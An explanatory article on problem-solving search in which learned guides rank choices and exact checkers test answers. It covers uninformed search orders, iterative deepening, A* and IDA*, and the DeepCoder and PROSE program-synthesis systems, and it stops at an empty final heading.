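# Learned guidance and symbolic checking in problem-solving search

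## The three parts: a search tree, a guide and a checker

Guided search with a checker is a problem-solving method with three parts. A search program builds possible answers one choice at a time. A trained model, the guide, predicts which choices are worth trying first. A separate exact program, the checker, tests each finished answer and accepts only those that pass. The method suits problems whose answers are slow to find but quick to test, such as scheduling, formal proof, writing short programs, and Sudoku.

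### A puzzle with 10,000 candidates

A small puzzle has all the parts in it. It comes from *DeepCoder* (2016), by Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, a paper on writing programs automatically from examples of what they should do. The puzzle supplies a list of numbers:

−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11

It also supplies a second list, which some short program produced from the first:

−12, −20, −32, −36, −68

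The task is to find a program that does this. To keep the numbers small, let a program be a chain of exactly four operations, each acting on the list that the previous one produced, and let there be ten operations to choose from: keep only the negative numbers, keep only the positive numbers, sort in ascending order, reverse the order, add 1, subtract 1, multiply by 2, multiply by 3, multiply by 4, and multiply by −1. (The language in *DeepCoder* is larger, with 34 functions and function arguments.)

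One answer is to keep the negative numbers, multiply by 4, sort, and reverse. Anyone can check this by hand in a minute, but finding it without guidance is harder, because ten options at each of four steps make 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 programs. Twelve of them work, since those four operations can come in any order as long as the reversal follows the sort. Trying programs at random without repeats would take about 770 tests on average to find one that works.

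The 10,000 programs are the tips of a *search tree*, which consists of all the partial solutions reachable from a starting point by adding one choice at a time. Here the starting point is the empty program. Each partial solution is a *node*, and to *expand* a node is to generate its possible next steps. Expanding the empty program gives ten one-step programs, and expanding "keep the negative numbers" gives the ten two-step programs that begin with that step. The *branching factor*, b, is the number of choices at each node, which is ten throughout this tree. The *depth*, d, of a node is the number of choices from the start to that node.

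A search program doesn't have the whole tree when it starts. It generates the tree piece by piece from a rule, and each piece takes computation. Under the formal definitions in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021), a search must expand a node's parent before it can expand the node or test whether it is an answer. The search can therefore reach a node deep in the tree only by expanding every node above it on the path from the root.

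With b choices at every node, the level at depth d holds b^d nodes. In the puzzle, the levels hold 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes, for a total of 11,111, and nine-tenths of them are on the last level. A fifth step would add 100,000 more, so a computer ten times as fast can search only one step deeper in the same time. Balog and colleagues put the number of programs in the fuller language at about 2 million for length three and about 10 billion for length five, so two more steps multiply the work by roughly 5,000. Testing 10 billion programs at a thousand a second would take nearly four months.

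### What the guide predicts and what the checker tests

The *guide* is the learned model that predicts which branches are likely to lead to an answer. In the puzzle, it can use several patterns in the target numbers. They are all negative, they all divide by 4, they are in descending order, and each is a multiple of a number in the first list. Balog and colleagues generated many programs by machine, with inputs and outputs for each, and trained a neural network on them. The network uses patterns like these to estimate how likely each function in the language is to occur somewhere in the program. The search then tries the likelier functions first.

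A guide of this kind ranks options that the search program has already listed, but some guides must also supply the options. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes searches in which each step is a passage of text from a language model. The number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length, so no program can list them all, and the model generates a handful of candidates. If none of these begins an answer, the search can't find one unless it returns to that step and has the model generate more.

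The *specification* is the precise statement of what counts as an answer. For the puzzle, the program must turn the first list into the second, with the same numbers in the same order. The *checker* is an exact program that uses fixed rules to accept or reject a proposed answer according to the specification. Here it runs the candidate program on the first list and compares the output with the second.

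A precise specification can fail to capture what somebody wanted. If the language allowed six steps, the program "add 1, keep the negative numbers, subtract 1, multiply by 4, sort, reverse" would also turn the first list into the second. But it would drop a −1 from any other list, because adding 1 makes it zero and the next step keeps only negative numbers. The checker would still be right to accept this program, since the specification covers only one list. Balog and colleagues use five examples for each program, which makes such accidents less likely. They treat choosing among programs that fit all the examples as a separate problem from the search.

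Guides and checkers are easy to confuse because both judge partial or finished answers. Sharon notes that some earlier accounts of language-model search confused them, and separates the estimate of how promising a partial solution looks from the test of whether a finished one is valid. That test need not be exact. No program can compute whether a story is good, for example, so designers let a language model judge creative writing. Such a judge may give different verdicts on the same story, and it is not a checker in the sense defined above.

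### Once round the loop

At any moment the search has a set of open nodes, which it has generated but not yet expanded or tested. Textbooks call this set the frontier. *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, from the online AI textbook at artint.info, gives the search loop in a few lines of code. The program removes one node from the frontier. If that node is an answer, the program returns it; otherwise it adds the node's children to the frontier and repeats. If the frontier is empty, nothing remains to try. The only real choice is which node to remove next, and the guide makes that choice.

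In the puzzle, the frontier starts with only the empty program, which the search expands into ten one-step programs. Suppose the guide ranks "keep the negative numbers" highest. The search expands that node, and its ten children join the nine one-step programs still waiting. The guide now ranks "keep the negatives, multiply by 4" highest, so the search expands that too. Sorting and reversing both look like good third steps. Suppose the guide ranks reversing slightly higher, which is a mistake because no program that starts with those three steps can work. The search still expands that node and picks the child that ends with a sort.

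This program has all four steps, so it goes to the checker. The checker runs it and gets −68, −36, −32, −20, −12. These are the right numbers in the wrong order, so the checker rejects the program. The search returns to the frontier, where "keep the negatives, multiply by 4, sort" is still open. The guide ranks it next, the search expands it, and the child that ends with a reversal produces the target list. The checker accepts this program, and the search stops after five expansions and two tests.

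The textbook's version tests a node when the search selects it, not as soon as it appears. artint.info gives two reasons. Testing may take a lot of computation, and delaying it can avoid unnecessary tests. Also, when some answers are better than others, the first to appear may not be the best.

### Soundness, completeness and the division of labour

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that fails the specification. If the checker in the puzzle had ignored order when comparing the lists, it would have been unsound, because it would have accepted the first candidate.

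A search is *complete* if it eventually finds an answer whenever one exists. This requires that every answer appear somewhere in the tree and that the search eventually reach every node. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, a paper on automated planning, sets out these two conditions for trees of partial plans. All twelve answers to the puzzle use the same four operations, including "reverse", so a search that removed "reverse" because of a low score would break the first condition by leaving no answers in the tree. The second condition can fail in an infinite tree, where some search orders can follow one endless branch and never return to the others.

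In these systems, the guide affects how long the search takes, and the checker determines which answers the search may return. With a perfect guide, the checker in the puzzle tests only one program, which works. The worst possible guide puts all twelve working programs last, so the checker rejects 9,988 programs before it accepts one. In both cases, the returned program turns the first list into the second. *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in a system that couples a neural network to exact solvers. The network changes the order of exploration but removes no options, so the solver stays as correct and complete as it was without the network. Keeping every option matters, as the missing "reverse" showed.

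Their system solves Sudoku, and the terms carry over with small changes. A node is a partly filled grid, and each branch from it writes a permitted digit into an empty cell. In the simplest version, the solver picks the cell with the fewest permitted digits, and the network ranks the digits for that cell. The branching factor now varies from node to node. Checking unfinished work against the rules also matters much more. A grid with 30 clues has 51 empty cells, and there are 9^51 ways to put digits in them, roughly 5 × 10^48. Yet only about 6.7 × 10^21 complete grids obey the rules of Sudoku, whatever the clues. If a row contains two 7s, no way of filling the remaining cells can make the grid valid, so the search can drop the whole branch immediately. A half-finished list program can seldom be ruled out this way, because a list in the wrong order may need only a later sort.

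Sudoku also shows that the gap between finding a solution and testing one extends beyond a single toy problem. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that the time to check an n-by-n grid grows only as n², while finding a solution may take exponential time. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. This class contains yes-or-no problems for which a program can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most complexity theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method solves the hardest of them. Kong and colleagues argue for joining networks to exact programs when three conditions all hold: people can state the hard rules precisely, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and breaking a rule has serious consequences. Many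 problems, including the creative-writing example, fail the first condition.

### From hand-written rules to trained guides

Search of this kind is about as old as artificial intelligence. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. For decades afterwards people mostly wrote the guidance by hand, as rules of thumb about which node looked closest to the goal. The A* algorithm of 1968 made one such scheme precise by adding the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost remaining. Learned guidance became prominent with games. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used trained networks to favour promising moves and to judge positions. Its successor AlphaZero, as *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) explains, trains its network on the results of its own searches,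 so the search and the network improve each other. No checker can certify during play that a move in Go is the right one, but a finished program or proof can be tested. *DeepCoder* applied a trained guide to the search for programs in 2016, and around the same time other groups trained networks to select useful premises for automated theorem provers and then to steer the proof search itself. From 2023 researchers also built search trees out of text from language models. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) groups AlphaGo with AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system for mathematics, as cases of search under neural guidance; Lean, software for writing and checking formal proofs, guarantees that AlphaProof's finished proofs are correct. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* applies AlphaZero's method to Tamarin, a tool for proving that security protocols do what their designers intend.

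## Depth-first, breadth-first and iterative-deepening search

The search loop does not specify which node to take from the frontier next. That node can be chosen by a simple fixed rule, without any guide, and most guided searches are variations on such rules. Breadth-first search takes the node that has been on the frontier longest, and depth-first search takes the one added most recently. Iterative deepening repeats depth-first search with a depth limit that rises by one each time.

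### Three orders on one tree

In this small tree, the nodes F and K are answers:

```
               A
           /       \
         B           C
       /   \       /   \
      D     E     F     G
     / \   / \
    H   I J   K
```

Breadth-first search keeps its frontier as a queue:

```
breadth_first(root):
    queue = [root]
    while queue is not empty:
        node = remove the oldest entry from queue
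        if node is an answer: return node
        add node's children to queue, left to right
    return "none"
```

Breadth-first search visits A, B, C, D, E, F and returns F. It finishes each level before starting the next, so the first answer it finds is always one of the shallowest. When it stops, the queue still holds G, H, I, J and K.

Depth-first search has a short recursive form:

```
depth_first(node):
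    if node is an answer: return node
    for each child of node, left to right:
        result = depth_first(child)
        if result is not "none": return result
    return "none"
```

Depth-first search visits A, B, D, H, I, E, J, K and returns K. At H it reaches a dead end, so it backs up to D and tries the next child, I. That fails too, so it backs up to B and goes down through E. It never visits C, so it misses F, which is one step closer to the root than K.

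Iterative deepening adds a limit to depth-first search:

```
iterative_deepening(root):
    for limit = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        cut = false
        result = limited(root, limit)
        if result is not "none": return result
        if cut is false: return "none"
```

limited(node, limit):
    if limit = 0:
        if node is an answer: return node
        if node has children: cut = true
        return "none"
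    for each child of node, left to right:
        result = limited(child, limit - 1)
        if result is not "none": return result
    return "none"
```

It runs three rounds on the small tree:

- Limit 0: A
- Limit 1: A, B, C
- Limit 2: A, B, D, E, C, F

In total, the search makes ten visits to six different nodes and returns F, as breadth-first search does. Two details of the code come from *Uninformed Search Strategies*, another section of the artint.info textbook. First, the procedure tests only nodes at the current limit, because earlier rounds have already tested the shallower ones. It therefore makes only six tests here, and the repeat visits add no calls to a slow checker. Second, the variable `cut` records whether the limit stopped the search from going deeper anywhere. If a round fails and the limit did stop it, a higher limit may help; otherwise, the search has covered the whole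 tree and can give up. Without `cut`, the procedure would run forever on a finite tree with no answer.

### Endless branches and full memories

Without the limit of four operations, the list puzzle's tree would be infinite. A depth-first search that tries the operations in their listed order would apply "keep the negative numbers" forever. The list would stop changing after the first step, but the search would never reach a dead end and back up, so it would never find answers four steps from the root.

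Depth-first search can run forever even when there are only a few places to go. In an example from *Uninformed Search Strategies*, a delivery robot can drive from A to B, from B to F, and from F back to B. Depth-first search can follow that loop forever while the routes through C and D remain unexplored on the frontier. Using a guide's probabilities doesn't necessarily prevent this. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) show in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* that a search that always expands the most probable node can get stuck following an infinite chain.

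A fixed depth limit would stop the endless descent, but it has to be chosen before anyone knows how deep the answers are. The search finds nothing if the limit is too low, and may do far more work than necessary if it is too high. With ten choices at each node and an answer at depth five, a search with a limit of eight could visit 111 million nodes when 111,111 would be enough.

Breadth-first search avoids this problem as long as every node has finitely many children, because each level is then finite and the search reaches every level in turn. But it must store each level to generate the next, and Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, calls this memory requirement its most critical drawback. In his example, a machine with room for a million words generates a million states a minute and stores each in one word, so its memory is full after one minute.

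Larger machines only delay the point at which breadth-first search runs out of memory. At 100 bytes a node, the tenth level of a tree with b = 10 takes up a terabyte, and a program that generates a million nodes a second reaches that size in about three hours. Depth-first search at the same depth stores only the current path and the untried siblings along it. There are at most 10 × 9 = 90 untried siblings, so the frontier fits in about nine kilobytes, and in practice the search runs out of time long before it runs out of memory.

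In the table, d is the depth of the shallowest answer, m is the depth of the deepest branch, and b is finite and greater than 1.

| | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Iterative deepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the worst case | proportional to b^d | proportional to b^m | proportional to b^d |
| Nodes in memory | proportional to b^d | at most about b × m | at most about b × d |
| Sure to find an answer if one exists | yes | only in a finite tree | yes |
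| First answer is a shallowest one | yes | not always | yes |

Some problems avoid the weaknesses that make depth-first search look worst here. In Sudoku, every answer to a grid with 51 empty cells lies at depth 51 and no branch goes deeper, so the search can't descend forever or return a deeper answer than necessary. Iterative deepening would waste its first 51 rounds, since none of them could reach a full grid. Iterative deepening is useful when the depth of the answer is unknown, as it is for a proof or program that can be any length.

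### What the repeated rounds cost

Starting again from the root in every round sounds wasteful. Take a tree with b = 10 that is five levels deep, and suppose its only answer is the last node on the last level. Breadth-first search generates every node once:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

Iterative deepening generates the 100,000 nodes at depth five once, the 10,000 at depth four twice, the 1,000 at depth three three times, and so on up to the root, which it generates six times:

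100,000 + 20,000 + 3,000 + 400 + 50 + 6 = 123,456

The repetition adds only about 11 percent, because nine-tenths of the tree is on the last level and the search goes there once.

For a general b, let S(k) be the number of nodes from the root down to depth k, which is also the number of visits in a full round with limit k:

S(k) = 1 + b + b² + … + b^k

Multiplying S(k − 1) by b gives every term of S(k) except the 1, so S(k − 1) = (S(k) − 1)/b. Each round therefore makes slightly less than 1/b as many visits as the round after it. Adding up all the rounds gives

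S(0) + S(1) + … + S(d) < S(d) × (1 + 1/b + 1/b² + …)

If s is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by b gives bs = b + s, so s = b/(b − 1). Breadth-first search makes S(d) visits over the same levels, so iterative deepening makes fewer than b/(b − 1) times as many visits.

For b = 10, that factor is 10/9, or about 1.11. For b = 3, it is 1.5. For b = 2, it is 2, and the true ratio soon approaches it. Iterative deepening makes 120 visits to breadth-first search's 63 at depth five, and 4,083 to 2,047 at depth ten. Korf's paper gives the constant as (1 − 1/b)^−2, which is 4 when b = 2, because he compares iterative deepening with only the b^d nodes of the last level. Breadth-first search visits almost twice that many when b = 2.

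The argument fails as b approaches 1, because the factor grows without limit. On a chain of 100 steps, which has 101 nodes, breadth-first search visits each node once, while iterative deepening makes 5,151 visits.

### What Korf proved

People had used iterative deepening before Korf's paper. The earliest documented case he found was Slate and Atkin's chess program, Chess 4.5. He assumed that others had rediscovered the method many times. He contributed a proof that, for one class of searches, no method improves on iterative deepening by more than a constant factor in time or memory, and none finds a shorter solution.

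That class is brute-force tree search, which uses only the starting point, the rule that generates next steps, and the test for an answer. The proof also assumes a constant branching factor b greater than 1. The claims are asymptotic, meaning that they compare only how time and memory grow with depth and ignore constant factors, such as the 2 for b = 2.

Iterative deepening finds a shortest answer because each round covers every node within its limit before the next round goes deeper. To prove the claim about time, Korf imagines an opponent who chooses where to put the answer. Level d has b^d nodes. If a method examines fewer than that, it leaves at least one unexamined, and the opponent can put the only answer there. So any brute-force method must do work proportional to b^d in the worst case, and iterative deepening does no more than that.

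A program that runs for b^d steps without repeating itself must pass through b^d different internal states, and it needs enough memory to tell them apart. Telling N states apart takes about log N bits, so b^d states take about d × log b bits, and the memory must grow at least in proportion to d. Iterative deepening's memory grows no faster than this, because it stores one path of at most d nodes.

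The opponent's trick works only because the search has no information about where the answer might be. A guide provides such information, so Korf's lower bound doesn't apply to a guided search. But a bad guide can still put the answer last, and then the search visits all those nodes.

### A limit on cost instead of depth

Depth is a poor measure when steps have different costs. The robot in the textbook may prefer three short drives to two long ones. One remedy is to expand the node with the lowest cost so far, which finds the cheapest answer but pays no attention to the goal. A* also counts the cost still to come. For each node n it computes

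f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the path from the start to n, and h(n) is a *heuristic*, an estimate of the cost that remains between n and an answer. A* always expands the open node with the lowest f.

*Informed (Heuristic) Search*, from the same textbook, traces this on the robot's map. From A, the robot can go to B at a cost of 2, to C at 3 or to D at 4. The estimates of the remaining cost are 5, 9 and 6, so the f values are 7, 12 and 10. A* expands B and finds E, with f = 7, and F, with f = 10. E looks close to the goal but is a dead end. F and D are now tied at 10. If A* takes F first, it finds only a longer route to D, with f = 13. It then expands D and reaches H, with f = 11, and from H it reaches the goal at a total cost of 11. It never expands C, which has f = 12, and would not have even if a huge network of roads lay beyond C.

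Ignoring C is safe only because the estimates are never too high. A heuristic is *admissible* if h(n) never exceeds the true cost of the cheapest way from n to an answer. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) give the example of airline distance between cities connected by roads, which is admissible because no road is shorter than the straight line. They prove that with an admissible heuristic, the first answer A* returns is a cheapest one, as long as every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. *Informed (Heuristic) Search* also requires a bound on the number of children at each node.

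A* returns an optimal answer if h doesn't overestimate. Suppose it is about to return an answer that costs more than the optimal one. Some node on the optimal path is still open, and its f is at most the optimal cost because h doesn't overestimate. That f is lower than the cost of the answer A* is about to return, so A* would have selected that node first.

An admissible h does not guarantee that A* will be fast. Setting h to zero everywhere is admissible, but if every step costs 1, A* then searches the tree level by level, like breadth-first search. A* has to expand every node it can reach along a path on which f stays below the cost of the cheapest answer. Raising the estimates without exceeding the true costs makes that set smaller. Orseau and Lelis describe Weighted A*, which multiplies an admissible h by a number w of at least 1, so its estimates can exceed the true costs. The first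 answer it finds costs at most w times as much as the cheapest, so the user accepts a limited loss of quality for a chance of finishing sooner.

A* keeps its whole frontier in memory, so it has the same memory problem as breadth-first search. Korf's algorithm, IDA*, avoids this by applying iterative deepening to f. It runs repeated depth-first searches, each of which turns back wherever f exceeds a threshold. The first threshold is the estimate at the root. Each later threshold is the smallest value of f that exceeded the previous one, so no answer is skipped between rounds. With an admissible heuristic, the first answer found is again optimal.

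He tested both algorithms on the Fifteen Puzzle, in which fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame with one empty square. His heuristic added up each tile's horizontal and vertical distance from its goal square. This sum can't overestimate the number of moves left, since each move shifts one tile by one square. On 100 random starting positions, IDA* found a shortest solution every time. The median processor time was 30 minutes, and the solutions averaged 53 moves. A* solved none of them because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 nodes, whereas IDA* generated over 1.5 million nodes a minute and kept very few of them in memory.

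Korf also argued that IDA* expands only a constant factor more nodes than A* on trees if the heuristic's error grows in proportion to the true cost. Under this condition, the number of nodes grows exponentially from round to round, so the last round outweighs the others. However, *On the Asymptotic Performance of IDA\** shows that a later version of the optimality analysis, which Korf published in 1988, is incorrect. On some trees that meet all of its conditions, the number of nodes IDA* expands exceeds that of A* by more than a constant factor.

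Helmert, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search*, describe the worst case for iterative deepening, in which every node has a different f and each new threshold adds only one node. A search that needs 1,000 nodes then makes 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 expansions. Raising the threshold in bigger jumps reduces the number of rounds, but the last jump can overshoot the optimal solution's f and include a much larger part of the tree.

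They limit the number of expansions as well as the cost. The algorithm sets an expansion budget and runs depth-first searches with different cost limits, stopping any that go over budget. It continues until it finds the lowest-cost answer or proves that the budget is too small, in which case it doubles the budget. When all costs are whole numbers, the total work is at most proportional to n × log C, where C is the cost of the lowest-cost answer and n is the number of nodes that cost no more than C.

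A neural network that predicts remaining cost by ordinary regression gives fractional values such as 23.71. *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Batching Heuristic Operations in Depth-First Heuristic Search* (2025) runs IDA* with neural heuristics on sliding tiles and Rubik's Cube. It avoids regression because a wide range of fractional values would require an algorithm other than IDA*.

### Repeated states

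Two nodes in a search tree can represent the same situation. In the list puzzle, "keep the negatives, multiply by 4" and "multiply by 4, keep the negatives" are different partial programs, but both give −68, −12, −20, −36, −32. Any two steps that complete one also complete the other. The shared situation is called a *state*, and a search that doesn't detect the repeat explores the same continuations twice.

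The waste can be enormous. Korf draws a row of points in which two separate links join each point to the next. After 30 steps there are only 31 points but more than a billion paths. Even an ordinary street grid with 400 crossings, 20 on each side, has about 35 billion routes from the top-left corner to the bottom-right if moves can only go right or down.

The defence that takes the least computation is to compare each new state with those already on the current path and drop it if it appears there. *Pruning the Search Space*, also from the textbook, calls this cycle pruning. In depth-first search, it takes little extra time and almost no memory. It would stop the robot looping between B and F, and it makes depth-first search complete on any finite map. It does not remove different routes to the same place, so all 35 billion routes through the grid remain.

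The stronger defence is to store every visited state and skip any that come up again. Looking up a state in a hash table takes roughly constant time, however many states the table holds. The extra memory hardly matters for breadth-first search, which already stores nearly every state it visits. In depth-first search, the table can grow exponentially with depth, which removes the method's main advantage, its low memory use. One compromise is a fixed-size table that keeps only the newest states and catches some of the repeats.

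Skipping states already visited can also lose answers. Suppose iterative deepening with a limit of five first reaches a state at depth five, where it has no steps left. Later in the same round, it reaches that state again at depth two. If it skips the state this time, it misses any answer up to three steps further on. It can safely skip a state only if the earlier visit was at least as shallow.

A* has a similar problem with cost, because the first path it finds to a state may not be the lowest-cost one. The problem disappears if the heuristic is *consistent*, meaning that h(n) is never more than the cost of going from n to any other node plus the estimate from that node. Straight-line distance has this property. With a heuristic that is admissible but not consistent, A* may have to reopen a state each time it finds a lower-cost path to it. Helmert and colleagues note that the number of expansions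 can then grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Which child to try first

All the traces on the small tree took children from left to right, but the three procedures don't require that order. Going from right to left, depth-first search visits A, C, G, F and stops after four nodes instead of eight. Breadth-first search in the same order visits A, C, B, G, F and stops after five nodes instead of six.

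The difference is much larger in the tree with b = 10 and a single answer at depth five. Depth-first search visits 6 nodes if it always tries the right child first and 111,111 if it always tries it last. Breadth-first search has to visit all 11,111 nodes in the first five levels whatever the order. Its total ranges from 11,112 to 111,111, so a perfect order can save it at most nine-tenths of the work. Iterative deepening makes 12,345 visits before its last round, and the order affects only that round, so its total ranges from 12,351 to 123,456.

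This is why a heuristic or a learned guide that ranks children can save depth-first search so many visits. A wrong ranking can also add many, because depth-first search explores everything below its first choice before it tries the second. In this tree, trying one wrong child at the root before the right one adds 11,111 visits, while the same mistake at the last step adds one.

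## Predicting the promising branch

A guide ranks the branches of a search tree by predicting something about the parts the search hasn't reached. It can predict the next step, the remaining distance to a solution, or a property of the finished answer.

### What a guide can predict

A *policy* gives each possible next step a probability, and the probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities. Suppose a policy gives "keep the negative numbers" a probability of 0.5 at the start of the list puzzle, and then gives "multiply by 4" a probability of 0.4. The two-step path has probability 0.2. Depth-first search can use the policy to order the children of each node. Best-first search compares all the open nodes across the tree and can expand the one with the most probable path.

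Multiplying step probabilities puts long paths at a disadvantage. Ten steps at 0.8 each give a path probability of about 0.11, so the search would first expand a single step with probability 0.2, even though the policy favoured every step of the longer path. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this in a search for formal proofs by dividing the sum of the steps' log probabilities by L^α, where L is the length of the path and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the same order as the plain product, while setting it to 1 makes the score the average log probability per step, which puts the ten-step path first.

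A trained network can also supply the heuristic for A*. Greedy best-first search uses the heuristic alone and ignores the cost so far.

A guide can also predict a property of the whole answer, such as which operations occur somewhere in the program. The search then favours those operations at every node. Such a guide needs to run only once per problem, whereas a policy or heuristic usually runs at every node or batch of nodes.

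One solved problem can supply labels for all of these predictions. The table shows what a guide could learn from the answer "keep the negatives, multiply by 4, sort, reverse".

| Prediction | Use in the search | Labels from the solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Next step (policy) | Orders children, or ranks open nodes by path probability | Four partial programs, each with the step that came next |
| Remaining cost (heuristic) | Added to the cost so far, as in A* | 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the five nodes on the path |
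| Property of the whole answer | Favours certain steps everywhere in the tree | These four operations occur and the other six don't |

These labels are imperfect. Three of the ten first steps in the puzzle can lead to an answer, but the policy's label credits only one of them. The heuristic's labels are too high whenever the search missed a shorter solution.

Which prediction helps most depends on the problem. In the puzzle, every program has exactly four steps, so the number of steps left can't distinguish a promising node from a hopeless one at the same depth. Orseau and Lelis trained several guided searches and tested each on 1,000 problems from each of three domains. In a puzzle from the video game *The Witness*, the player draws a path that separates cells of different colours. A search with only a learned policy solved all 1,000 of these puzzles with an average of 520 expansions, while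 Weighted A* with a learned heuristic solved 999 and averaged over 18,000. On five-by-five sliding tiles, the policy search solved only 9 problems and Weighted A* solved all 1,000. One variant that used both a policy and a heuristic solved every test problem in all three domains.

### DeepCoder

The list puzzle comes from DeepCoder, a system that Balog and colleagues trained to predict which of 34 functions occur in a program. Ten of these are complete operations, such as sorting, reversing and summing a list. Five others, such as "apply this to every number" and "keep the numbers that pass this test", need a second function as the operation or test. The remaining 19 are these second functions, such as "multiply by 4" and "is negative".

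Training data for this prediction is easy to make. Balog and colleagues enumerated programs in the language, discarded those with a redundant step or a shorter equivalent, and ran the rest on suitable inputs. The labels came from the text of each program, which shows the functions it uses.

The network takes five input-output examples of the same unknown program. It turns each number into 20 learned values, passes each example through three layers of 256 units, and averages the five results. It then uses the average to compute 34 probabilities, one for each function. The depth-first search can then examine about three million programs a second without running the network again.

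Ordered depth-first search uses the probabilities directly. At every node it tries the functions from most to least probable.

"Sort and add" uses the predicted probabilities to limit the search. It first runs a depth-first search with an active set containing only the most probable functions. If that search fails, it adds one or more of the next most probable functions and starts again. Like iterative deepening, it repeats earlier work in each round, but it expands the set of functions while keeping the maximum program length fixed. Every function eventually becomes active, so the early limits don't permanently rule out any program within that length.

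The two methods can perform very differently with the same predictions. Suppose the network's top four operations for the list puzzle are reverse, sort, multiply by 4 and keep the negatives, in that order. This predicts perfectly which operations occur, but no answer begins with a reversal. Ordered depth-first search therefore tests 1,000 programs that fail before it tries another first step, and it finds an answer on test 1,024. Random guessing would need about 770 tests on average. Sort and add starts with one active operation and adds one each round. It tests 1 program in the first round, 16 in the second and 81 in the third, then finds an answer on the 76th program of the fourth, for a total of 174 tests.

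Sort and add does badly if the network ranks even one necessary operation very low. If "keep the negatives" falls to tenth place, ordered depth-first search needs only six more tests, while sort and add goes through nine failed rounds and needs 16,363.

Balog and colleagues compared the methods on 500 programs of length three, all of which behaved differently from the training programs. As a baseline, they ran the same searches with each function's overall frequency in place of the network's predictions. The table gives the time limit that each search needed to solve a given share of the tasks.

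| | 20% of tasks | 40% of tasks | 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, frequencies | 41 ms | 126 ms | 314 ms |
| Depth-first, network | 2.7 ms | 33 ms | 110 ms |
| **Speedup** | **15.2×** | **3.9×** | **2.9×** |
| Sort and add, frequencies | 80 ms | 335 ms | 861 ms |
| Sort and add, network | 1.3 ms | 6.1 ms | 27 ms |
| **Speedup** | **62.2×** | **54.6×** | **31.5×** |

DeepCoder hypothesizes that the gap arises because the network's prediction suits sort and add better. Depth-first search loses a lot of time when the first function is wrong, so it needs a prediction of which functions come early. The network predicts only whether a function occurs at all, which is what sort and add needs. The puzzle shows the same effect.

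However, the speedups exaggerate the difference between the two searches with the network, because sort and add had the slower baseline and so had more to gain. For solving 60 percent of the tasks, its speedup is about eleven times that of depth-first search, but when both use the network, it is only about four times as fast.

There is also a mathematical reason for the match. Let T be the program length and suppose that searching with C active functions takes time proportional to C^T. If the search succeeds once A functions are active, and it added them one at a time, the total is

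1^T + 2^T + … + A^T ≤ A^(T+1)

A depends only on the lowest-ranked necessary function. Balog and colleagues use this to show that an upper bound on the expected time is smallest when the search adds functions in order of their true individual probabilities. To minimize this bound, the network can therefore estimate each function's probability separately and ignore which functions tend to occur together.

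"DeepCoder: Learning to Write Programs" also describes a network trained to write whole programs by itself, one symbol at a time, with a search among its most likely outputs. This method took 292 seconds to solve 20 percent of the tasks, while sort and add took 1.3 milliseconds. A DeepCoder network trained on programs of up to four steps still sped up the search for five-step programs, partly because sort and add could bring in functions that the network had missed.

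### Predicting the best program in a branch

DeepCoder makes one prediction for the whole tree. The system in *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues, 2018) instead makes a new prediction at selected branching points. It builds on PROSE, the Microsoft software that Excel uses to generate text-editing programs from examples.

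PROSE works backwards from the output. To turn "Yann" into "Y.L", a program could join two pieces of text. If the first piece is "Y", the second must be ".L", so PROSE searches for a program that produces each piece. Every program it builds this way fits the example, but many don't do what the user meant. A separate function therefore scores each program by how well it is likely to work on other inputs. The neural network predicts the best score the search could find in each branch.

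The labels come from complete searches. Vijayakumar and colleagues ran PROSE without the network on 65 percent of their 375 real customer tasks and recorded the best score it found after each choice. This gave about 400,000 labelled decisions, enough to train the network without the artificial programs that DeepCoder needed.

The search explores the branch with the highest predicted score first. It moves on to the next branch only if that branch's predicted score is higher than the score of the worst program it has just found. This saves time, but an incorrect prediction can make the search skip the program the user wanted, whereas the sort and add method would only take longer to find it.

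Given one example for each of 73 test tasks, the guided system found a program that worked on all the other inputs in 68.5 percent of cases, compared with 67.1 percent for PROSE alone, a difference of one task. The guided system was 1.67 times as fast on average on tasks that took PROSE at least half a second, and up to 12 times as fast on individual tasks. Vijayakumar and colleagues also combined DeepCoder's kind of prediction with PROSE. That version was 1.82 times as fast but found a correct program in only 36 percent of cases, because it often eliminated the branches that contained one. A variant trained with three examples reached 63 percent.

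The guided system was slower than PROSE on some tasks because running the network also takes time. A more elaborate network ordered pairs of branches correctly 96.4 percent of the time on the test tasks, compared with 91.1 percent for the simpler one. But it took so long to run that it eliminated any speedup, so the guided system used the simpler network.

Large language models have since largely replaced specialised networks like these. They don't need a fixed list of functions, because they can write the next step or the whole program as text. They can also accept a task description in ordinary language, which Balog and colleagues named as a goal for future work. In a tree search, a language model usually acts as a policy. In BFS-Prover, a seven-billion-parameter model suggests several next steps at each node, and Lean runs them. Each step either completes the proof, leads to a new node,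 or produces an error and ends that branch.

### Training on solved problems

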